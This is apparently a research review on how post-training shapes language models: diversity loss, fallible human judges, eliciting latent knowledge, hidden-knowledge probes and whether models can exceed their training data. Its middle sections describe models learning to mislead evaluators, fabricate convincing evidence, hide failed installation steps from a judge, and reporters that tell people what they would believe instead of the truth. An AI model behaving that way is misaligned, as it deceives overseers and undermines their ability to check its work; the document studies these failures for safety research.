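Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some responses offered several metaphors). The river appeared in 90.2% of the original study's responses. Time was one of the topics with the least varied responses, out of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

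Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The measurements therefore show that models give only a small share of the valid answers, but not how much the frequencies of their answers differ from those of people's answers.

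### Fewer errors or less variety

A model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers, which is unobjectionable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained after each training stage, averaged over 15 tasks. Instruct is the version that answers without reasoning first, and RL-Zero skips demonstrations and preference training.

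| Version | After demonstrations | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss in Think came from imitation. Just two other models wrote its demonstrations, whereas Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. Think's preference pairs didn't come from human judges either, so a human taste for familiar wording can't directly explain much of the loss.

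For tasks with automatic tests, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all responses with the variety of the correct ones. The balance differed greatly between tasks:

- **Programming (MBPP, a set of short Python problems).** Only 38% of the lost variety was also lost among correct programs. Most of the narrowing came from removing programs that didn't work.
- **Following formatting instructions (IFEval).** 83% of the loss was among correct responses. These tests check requirements such as length and leave the content open, so responses can differ in many valid ways.

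School mathematics problems have one right answer, so narrowing does the user little harm. The base model was right on 56% of single attempts and Think on 93%, but with 16 attempts per problem, both found the right answer to at least 94% of the problems. Training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Stories have no test of correctness, so the two effects are harder to separate. The base model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while Think and Instruct produced stories as varied as about 2.6. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The narrower models are better for a reader who wants one story, but worse for anyone who wants many different ones. Think also lost 78% of its variety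 on questions about contested values, where a single perspective may leave out views that many people hold.

### Getting the variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. They base this on an experiment that stopped Think from reasoning before it answered. This made its answers less accurate but hardly more varied, and other changes work better.

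Zhang and colleagues tested prompting a model for five responses together with their probabilities. They had versions of Tülu 3 with 70 billion parameters write poems, and scored how varied the poems were on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after training on demonstrations and to 10.8% after preference training. With the new prompt, it stayed at around 30%.

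Much of the benefit may come from asking for several responses at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes from ordinary prompts scored 1.83, those from a request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from a request for five jokes with probabilities scored 3.01. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the valid answers covered 93% of them, compared with 78% for Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

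Rewording a request for a single answer also helps, though less clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

A person who simply asks for one story gets none of these benefits unless the developer changes the prompt behind the scenes or trains the model differently. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several training methods meant to preserve variety, including DivPO, which favours good but rare responses when selecting preference data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid responses.

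## When human judges cannot check the answer

Preference training works best when judges can tell good responses from bad ones. A judge who can't tell still has to choose, so the choice depends on how good each response looks, and training makes responses that look good more likely.

Judges may be unable to check an answer for different reasons:

- **Missing expertise.** Someone who has never studied tax law can read an answer about it carefully and still overlook a mistake.
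- **Missing time or attention.** Someone with three minutes to judge an answer about a long story can't read the story properly, even though it would settle the question.
- **Missing access to the facts.** Someone who sees only the final message from an automated assistant can't know that an earlier step failed, however expert or patient they are.

A longer deadline would help with the story, but not with the failed step.

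### How hidden errors survive training

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain errors that judges always spot, and 10% contain errors that judges never spot. If training removes every answer that judges reject, and judges rate the rest equally, 86% of the remaining answers are correct and 14% contain hidden errors. The model is more accurate, but judges now miss all of its errors, up from a quarter.

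The result is worse if hidden errors make an answer look better, as an invented statistic might. If judges prefer such answers to correct ones by 60 to 40, training multiplies the odds of getting one rather than a correct answer by 1.5 to the power β, just as it did for agreement with a user's false belief. Once the obvious errors are gone, the share of correct answers falls to 44% at β = 5 and 9% at β = 10.

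### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs.

The rewards imitated fallible judges. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had noticed that people usually tried two or three simple test cases, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

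They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
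|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate on the reading task, so the judges in the first row did worse than chance after the model was trained. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

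The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Their comments suggest that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often than the earlier version. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

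When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible during training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to about 480. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it.

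Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the model with the other two rewards. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

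The original results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training produces misleading models. They are stronger evidence about an extreme case, where the reward comes from a judge with no access to the facts. The repeat suggests that similar training can improve accuracy when the judge can see the evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After preference training, the share of responses that received the top rating from evaluators rose sharply, to more than 80%. But misleading language also became more common, including "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression.

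### When a close vote hides a large difference

Judges can also choose correctly but only just. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a judge's choice as

log-odds = d + k × Δ

where Δ is how much better one response is on full consideration, k is how well the judge can detect the difference, and d is any default preference, such as a preference for a familiar format. (Xing writes β for k.) With no default preference, a 50–50 vote may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better and judges can't see why. A standard reward model gives them equal scores in both cases.

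Xing gives an example in which the majority is right about every pair, but the reward model still learns the wrong ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C are written in plain language, so judges easily see that B is better and choose it over C 88% of the time. A is technical and hard to compare with the others, so judges choose it over each of them only 60% of the time. A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and B wins 64%. The learned scores follow these averages, so the reward model ranks B first.

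More votes won't correct that ranking. Even for a single pair of answers, votes are much less informative when attention (k) is poor. Suppose the gap between the two answers is 1 and there is no default preference. Identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes when k is 1 and at least 325 when k is 0.1, while no number of votes is enough when k is 0.

Votes alone can't show whether a difference is small or just hard to see, but response times might help. In one experiment, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is unclear how well this would work for judging chatbot answers, since someone who overlooks a subtle error may also decide quickly.

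Some votes may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges who are rational but see only part of the model's work. In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a piece of software and can run the command so that any error messages are discarded. The judge sees only the resulting log. The values in this table are invented to show how the example works:

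| What happens | What the log shows about the software | Value to the judge, if they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | A success message | 10 |
| Installation fails, error shown | An error message | −2 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −6 |
| Assistant doesn't try | Nothing | 0 |

If installation succeeds half the time, trying openly is worth 4 on average, trying with errors hidden is worth 2, and not trying is worth 0. The assistant should therefore try openly.

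But when the log is empty, the judge must guess why. If they think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, they value the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is better than an error message. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4, so training favours it over trying openly. With these values, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the judge puts the chance that an empty log conceals a failure above one in three.

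Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can turn on detailed logging, which the judge finds tedious. If the judge assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, training teaches the assistant to turn on logging, even though the judge would be better off without it.

Lang and colleagues call these two problems "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification". They prove that the model must show at least one of them if training for the judge's approval doesn't produce the best result and what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, but it assumes that the judge's beliefs don't adapt to what the model has learned. A rational judge who knew exactly how the model behaved would estimate its value correctly on average, but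 real judges rarely know this.

Training can correct for a judge's limited view if developers know what the judge believes on seeing each log. This correction led to the best action in three of four simulated cases where standard training failed. It can't always work, because some facts never affect the judge's choices. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so developers can't learn from the judge's comparisons whether the judge would mind the difference.

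### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

Judges with limited access can ask the model what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explain why it may be hard to train a model to answer honestly.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good, but some plans are too complicated for them to follow. One of those plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a fake in front of the camera.

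Developers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. The argument that this may fail has five steps:

1. The predictor represents the relevant facts in some form. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the thief will leave a fake, the theft must be part of its calculation.
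2. People can reliably label only the cases they understand.
3. In those cases, the true answer is also the answer a person would give after watching the video.
4. Two kinds of reporter therefore fit all the labels. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video.
5. The two give different answers only when a person would be fooled, and there are no reliable labels for those cases.

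| Case | Correct label available? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The camera shows a theft | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| The thief leaves a convincing fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

If people label every training case correctly, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels can't determine which one training produces. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it also predicts their mistakes.

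One objection is that honest reporting should be simpler to learn. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to find information the predictor has already computed. If training favours simple solutions, it should produce the translator.

Christiano and colleagues reply that this depends on the predictor. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people think, so it doesn't grow when the predictor does. The translator may become more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world becomes less like ours. If the predictor tracked only atoms, for example, the translator would need a rule for deciding which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a room. At some point, translating could be harder than simulating a person.

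Another version of the objection is that developers could penalise slow reporters, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's calculations while the human simulator has to reason from the video afresh. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising and don't rule it out. The penalty fails if the reasoning people need for the training cases is easy, because simulating that reasoning then takes little computation.

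The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, later held a competition for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample to this proposal is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then describes that situation.

All these replies are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people. They don't claim that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Someone can therefore accept their argument and still expect honest reporting to be common in current models, but needs experiments to support that expectation.

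### Evidence that models know more than they state

Researchers have trained probes on models' internal activations to look for knowledge the models don't state. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the answer's tokens. According to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), they also found that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one.

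*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowing an answer as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, the study pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one from a list of many possible answers, and measures the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal values ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

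They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer if it never appeared. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, which may have misled Google's Gemma 2 9B:

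| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

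Across all the questions, the probe's share of correctly ranked pairs was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's share. It was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A model can "know" an answer in this sense without being sure of it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" the highest score but less than a 50% chance of being correct. A probe that scored answers at random would sometimes rank the right one first, especially when there are few alternatives, so some of the 9% may be luck.

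Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers a model had written, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answers that were missing, which requires already knowing them.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe shows that information about correctness is present in a model's internal values, but not that the model uses it when it answers. *Not One Belief* warns that the probe may also have learned to do part of the task itself, instead of reading something the model had already computed.

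People also have to train the probe on answers they can label, which leads back to the problem of the vault. If the truth always matches what people believe in the training examples, a probe that detects human belief does as well as one that detects truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates a similar ambiguity. When the answer a model is supposed to give is always true, and the model always gives it, a probe can't separate the true answer from the expected one. Testing on more examples of the same kind won't reveal the problem, so researchers need cases in which the two differ.

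Such tests have had mixed results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated versions of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell by about 25% when a probe trained on one dataset was used on others, but held up after training on more than 40 datasets. In another study it cites, when a model was instructed to deceive, probes followed the output it had been told to give, not the truth. The paper itself proposes that models contain several signals of truth, some general and some specific to one subject.

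Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on their programming model, which had learned from flawed rewards. The probe did little better than chance, although the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Wen's model may not have internally represented its programs as wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

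Gekhman and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by using questions with known answers. Their results are good evidence that models can encode facts they don't output, but the results don't show that a probe would identify the right answer when no person knows it.

### Giving judges more help

Another approach is to help judges check more. A model can write a critique that points out possible mistakes, two models can debate opposite answers, or a judge can check a long answer in small steps. In Xing's terms, this helps if it raises k for the comparisons that matter. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the minimum number of votes by a factor of about 25. Choosing more carefully which pairs to show judges doesn't raise k if they still can't see the difference.

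The right kind of help depends on what the judge lacks. A critique can save time by pointing to the relevant sentence in a long story. A debater can make up for the judge's missing expertise by explaining an opponent's mistake in terms the judge can check. Neither helps with the software installation unless the assisting model can see the command that hid the error and show it to the judge.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Khan and colleagues reported that judges who couldn't read the whole story answered more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). According to Chandna and colleagues, these judges had several other sources of information, which the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study lacked.

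It is less clear whether this kind of help exposes errors that training has made hard to notice. A method that catches ordinary mistakes could still miss them. Wen and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found that one critique study had tested subtle, misleading errors, but most work on assisted judging had not.

To help human judges in the vault example, Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the machinery, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This would give correct labels for some cases that fool observers, so a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated an extremely careful person, who checks for every trick people know, would still fit the labels and would fail only on tricks that no person understands.

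AI assistants could teach people about more of these tricks. But Christiano and colleagues argue that even honest assistants that worked as intended might not be able to explain everything the predictor had learned at a reasonable cost. In their example, a model that predicts how a protein folds and can also explain why could be much more expensive to train than one that only predicts. A developer who could afford only the cheaper model would have accurate predictions without an explanation that people could check.

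## Whether a model can know more than the people it learned from

The predictor that guards the diamond can register a theft that no person has noticed. A model trained only on what people wrote might seem unable to get ahead of them in this way. The argument for such a ceiling has three steps:

1. Training moves a model towards the human response distribution.
2. A model that matches this distribution answers as people do.
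3. It therefore can't know anything that none of those people knew.

A model can know more than any one person it learned from, in the sense that it can cover more subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which few people can do. The argument that a model can't know more than those people is more serious when it concerns a single question, which the model would have to answer more reliably than every one of them, or answer when none of them could.

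The first step is true of text prediction and of imitating demonstrations, at least at the optimum, but not of training on checkable outcomes. The ceiling argument therefore applies to what a model can learn from human text alone, and most of the dispute is over its other two steps.

### Why an average can't beat the best expert

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the second step. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, and each recorded answer comes from one expert chosen at random. A model that matches the records is right as often as the experts are on average. If three experts are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best expert is right at least as often as the model.

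The proof needs three conditions. The software must sample from the model's probabilities without changing them, every expert must answer the same mix of questions, and the test must use the kinds of questions the experts have answered. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways for a model to beat its experts, each of which drops one condition.

| How the model beats its experts | Condition it drops | What the data must contain |
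|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Unchanged sampling | Errors that differ from person to person |
| Selecting the right expert | The same mix of questions for everyone | More writing from people on subjects they know |
| Combining skills | Test questions like those in the data | Knowledge that fits together, and examples of combining it |

### Removing noise from chess moves

Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. They kept only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against a chess program.

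At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. As the proof predicts, they didn't beat the best players in their training data when the software sampled from their probabilities unchanged.

Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for much of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common choice.

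The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger group's moves were also less varied, so a vote had less to correct. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that any of the models found ideas beyond those of human players, and describe the effect as "just denoising of errors".

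### Selecting the right expert

Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each expert scores 70%. A model trained on what each expert wrote about their own field scores 90%, without any change to its sampling temperature.

Experts don't have to keep strictly to their own fields. If a share g of the text about each field comes from its expert, the model's accuracy is

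0.9g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5 + 0.4g

This is 70% if both experts write equally about everything, 82% if g is 0.8, and 90% if g is 1. Abreu and colleagues derive a more general condition. For a model to beat two experts a and b in this way, the average of

(accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share of text from a − share of text from b)

over the test questions must be positive. In other words, people must tend to write more about the questions they answer better than others do.

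To test this, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts, replaced the people and places with fictional ones, and gave simulated experts different parts of it. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on paragraphs by these experts. In one version, each expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts, but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model answered nearly all questions correctly. Its accuracy fell when experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

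Unlike voting, selection can overcome a popular misconception, but only if the people who know better write enough about the subject or the text contains clues to who they are, such as the footnotes in the example about Australia's capital. The penny story survives in training text because neither condition holds well enough.

### Combining what different people know

Suppose one person writes that Ana Ruiz works for a certain firm, and another writes that the firm is based in Lima. Neither knows where Ana's employer is based, but the answer follows from the two statements together.

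Abreu and colleagues tested questions like this with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They trained it on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model learned nearly all the single facts but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that needed facts from two experts. A simple shortcut, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, would have scored about 20%.

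The score rose steadily with the number of combined examples in training, so the model seems to have learned combining facts as a skill. Its accuracy rose to more than 60% when it could write out the middle step, in this case the name of the firm. Each step then needs only a fact that some expert knew.

People have also made discoveries this way. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, a hypothesis that was implicit in the papers but unknown to the people who wrote them. A later clinical trial gave it some support.

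The experiment with Llama shows that a model can sometimes do this, though far less reliably than it can recall single facts. The experiment also used questions in a familiar form. Abreu and colleagues say their three routes leave out "skill discovery", in which a model would develop an ability that none of its experts had.

### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Someone who picks the primes 89 and 97 can easily multiply them and write "8633 = 89 × 97". A model that has read only "8633 =" must factor the number to predict what follows. Suppose the writer picks both primes at random from the 21 two-digit primes. A model that ignores the product has a loss of about 3.0 nats on the first prime, while a model that factors it has a loss of about 0.7, because it still doesn't know which prime the writer put first.

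*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a predictor needs more than the abilities of the people it predicts. Much of what people publish is easy to write down but hard to predict. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, a scientist can report the result of an experiment by reading an instrument, but a model would have to predict that result from the description of the method. An essay that took days to write is also harder to predict word by word than to read.

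Someone who reliably predicts which mistake a person will make may need to know both the right answer and how the person thinks, even though the person needn't understand the mistake. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. The small arithmetic model in Joshi and colleagues' experiment seemed to work this way, computing both the true and the false answer before selecting one.

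If Yudkowsky is right, the third step of the ceiling argument doesn't follow from the second. A model could perfectly match what people write and still have abilities those people lack, because it needed those abilities to match their writing.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised several objections. One was that an incentive to learn something doesn't mean a network can learn it. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT model won't factor large numbers. Another reader rejected his claim that the training task is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also predict their sensory input and that this task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to answer the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities beyond those shown in the text.

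His argument succeeds against that claim. It leaves open how much of the possible ability real models acquire from text.

### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues tested whether prediction can teach a model a method that was not used to produce its data. They wrote a program that generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The model saw part of this table and then the sequence. The program looked up each probability, but the model had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols it had seen so far.

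When part of the table was missing, the trained model's loss matched the lowest possible for a predictor that used the visible probabilities and estimated the others. The model had learned to infer the missing probabilities, which the program never needed to do.

Another experiment shows the limits of learning through prediction. A program applied a fixed rule to a row of bits (zeros and ones) and hid some of the original bits from the model. There are 2ʰ possibilities for h hidden bits, and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with h. Working out the missing bits would improve the model's predictions, but learning to do so soon took too much computing power.

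Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner can extract under such limits, which they call epiplexity. Consider all the programs that a learner could run with its computing power, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average loss on the data when using it

with both measured in bits. Epiplexity is the first term, which counts the structure the learner has found. The second term counts what still looks random to it. Shuffled pixels have a large second term and almost no first term, because no program that the learner could run would find a pattern in them.

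Epiplexity depends on the learner as well as the data, and even on the order in which the data appears. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess records in two formats that contained the same information. One gave the moves and then the final board, which the model can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to work backwards to predict the moves. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were no better at chess puzzles than models that had learned from the first, but they were much better at judging which side was ahead.

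So a model may learn more from a text than its writers deliberately put there. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth, because a consistent false rule, like those in Krestnikov's experiments, counts as structure too.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Labels can set a ceiling of their own, if a model learns to copy the errors of the person who wrote them. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of the human. They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one recovered:

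(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. When GPT-4 was trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels for language tasks, it typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered more when the training method let it favour its own confident answers over the teacher's labels. Results were much worse for reward models, which matter most for preference training.

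A student can beat its teacher because the labels mainly identify the task, which the student already knows a lot about from earlier training. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it departs from the teacher's labels. A student flexible enough to copy all of the teacher's errors would not improve on the teacher.

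This is good evidence that a model can exceed the person who labels its data. It is weaker evidence against the ceiling argument, because GPT-4 had already learned from a huge amount of text by people who could do these tasks well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a model with abilities beyond anyone in its training data might respond differently to human labels.

### What the text doesn't determine

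All the routes so far depend on the training data containing the answer in some form. Voting fails if most people make the same mistake, and selection fails if nobody knows the right answer. If someone tosses a coin in private, tells nobody and forgets the result, no text can help a model guess how it landed, so the model will be right half the time however powerful it is.

Information theory states this as an inequality. Let F be a fact, D the training data and M a model trained only on that data. Then

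I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D)

where I is mutual information. Training can't add information about the coin that the data lacks.

The inequality doesn't stop a model from discovering a theorem, because the theorem follows from axioms already in the text. The model needs computation to find it, not more data. Finzi and colleagues note that standard information theory leaves out this difference between computation and data because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, who already has everything that follows from the data. What no contributor knew therefore includes both consequences that nobody had worked out, which a model could in principle derive, and facts that left no trace in the data, which it could only guess.

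Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text leaves out something more basic. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and doesn't know English, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how one of the people will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

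The octopus handles small talk easily. But when the person it is talking to is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as a relation between language and something outside it.

Models trained only on text can build representations of what the text describes. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent world models and latent variable estimation in chess-playing language models*, trained a model on written chess moves and found that probes could recover the position of the pieces and the players' skill from its internal values. Changing those values changed how the model played, and raising its internal estimate of skill improved its play, so it was using that information.

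This reply is convincing for chess, where the moves determine the board, but the messages between the islands don't determine what happens when a stick hits a bear. Web text is somewhere in between, since it includes physics textbooks, instructions for making weapons and many accounts of bears. An octopus that had read all of it might cope well. It still couldn't answer questions about things on the islands that nobody had written about, and Bender and Koller could still deny that its useful answers showed understanding.

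The physicist's version of this objection is that language models lack physical experience. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they have no way to invent new explanatory hypotheses, using Einstein's general theory of relativity as his main example. According to the summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy holds that Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis in the data when Einstein began, so Einstein couldn't have reached the theory by compressing observations. On this view, a language model has words like "falling" and "acceleration" but not the experience that gives them physical meaning. Zahavy suggests training models in simulated worlds where they can act.

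### Models trained on text from before a given year

One way to test these arguments is to train a model only on text from before a discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a current model to forget everything after the cutoff isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question.

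Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested related models on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, by showing them a few example programs and giving them 100 attempts at each new problem.

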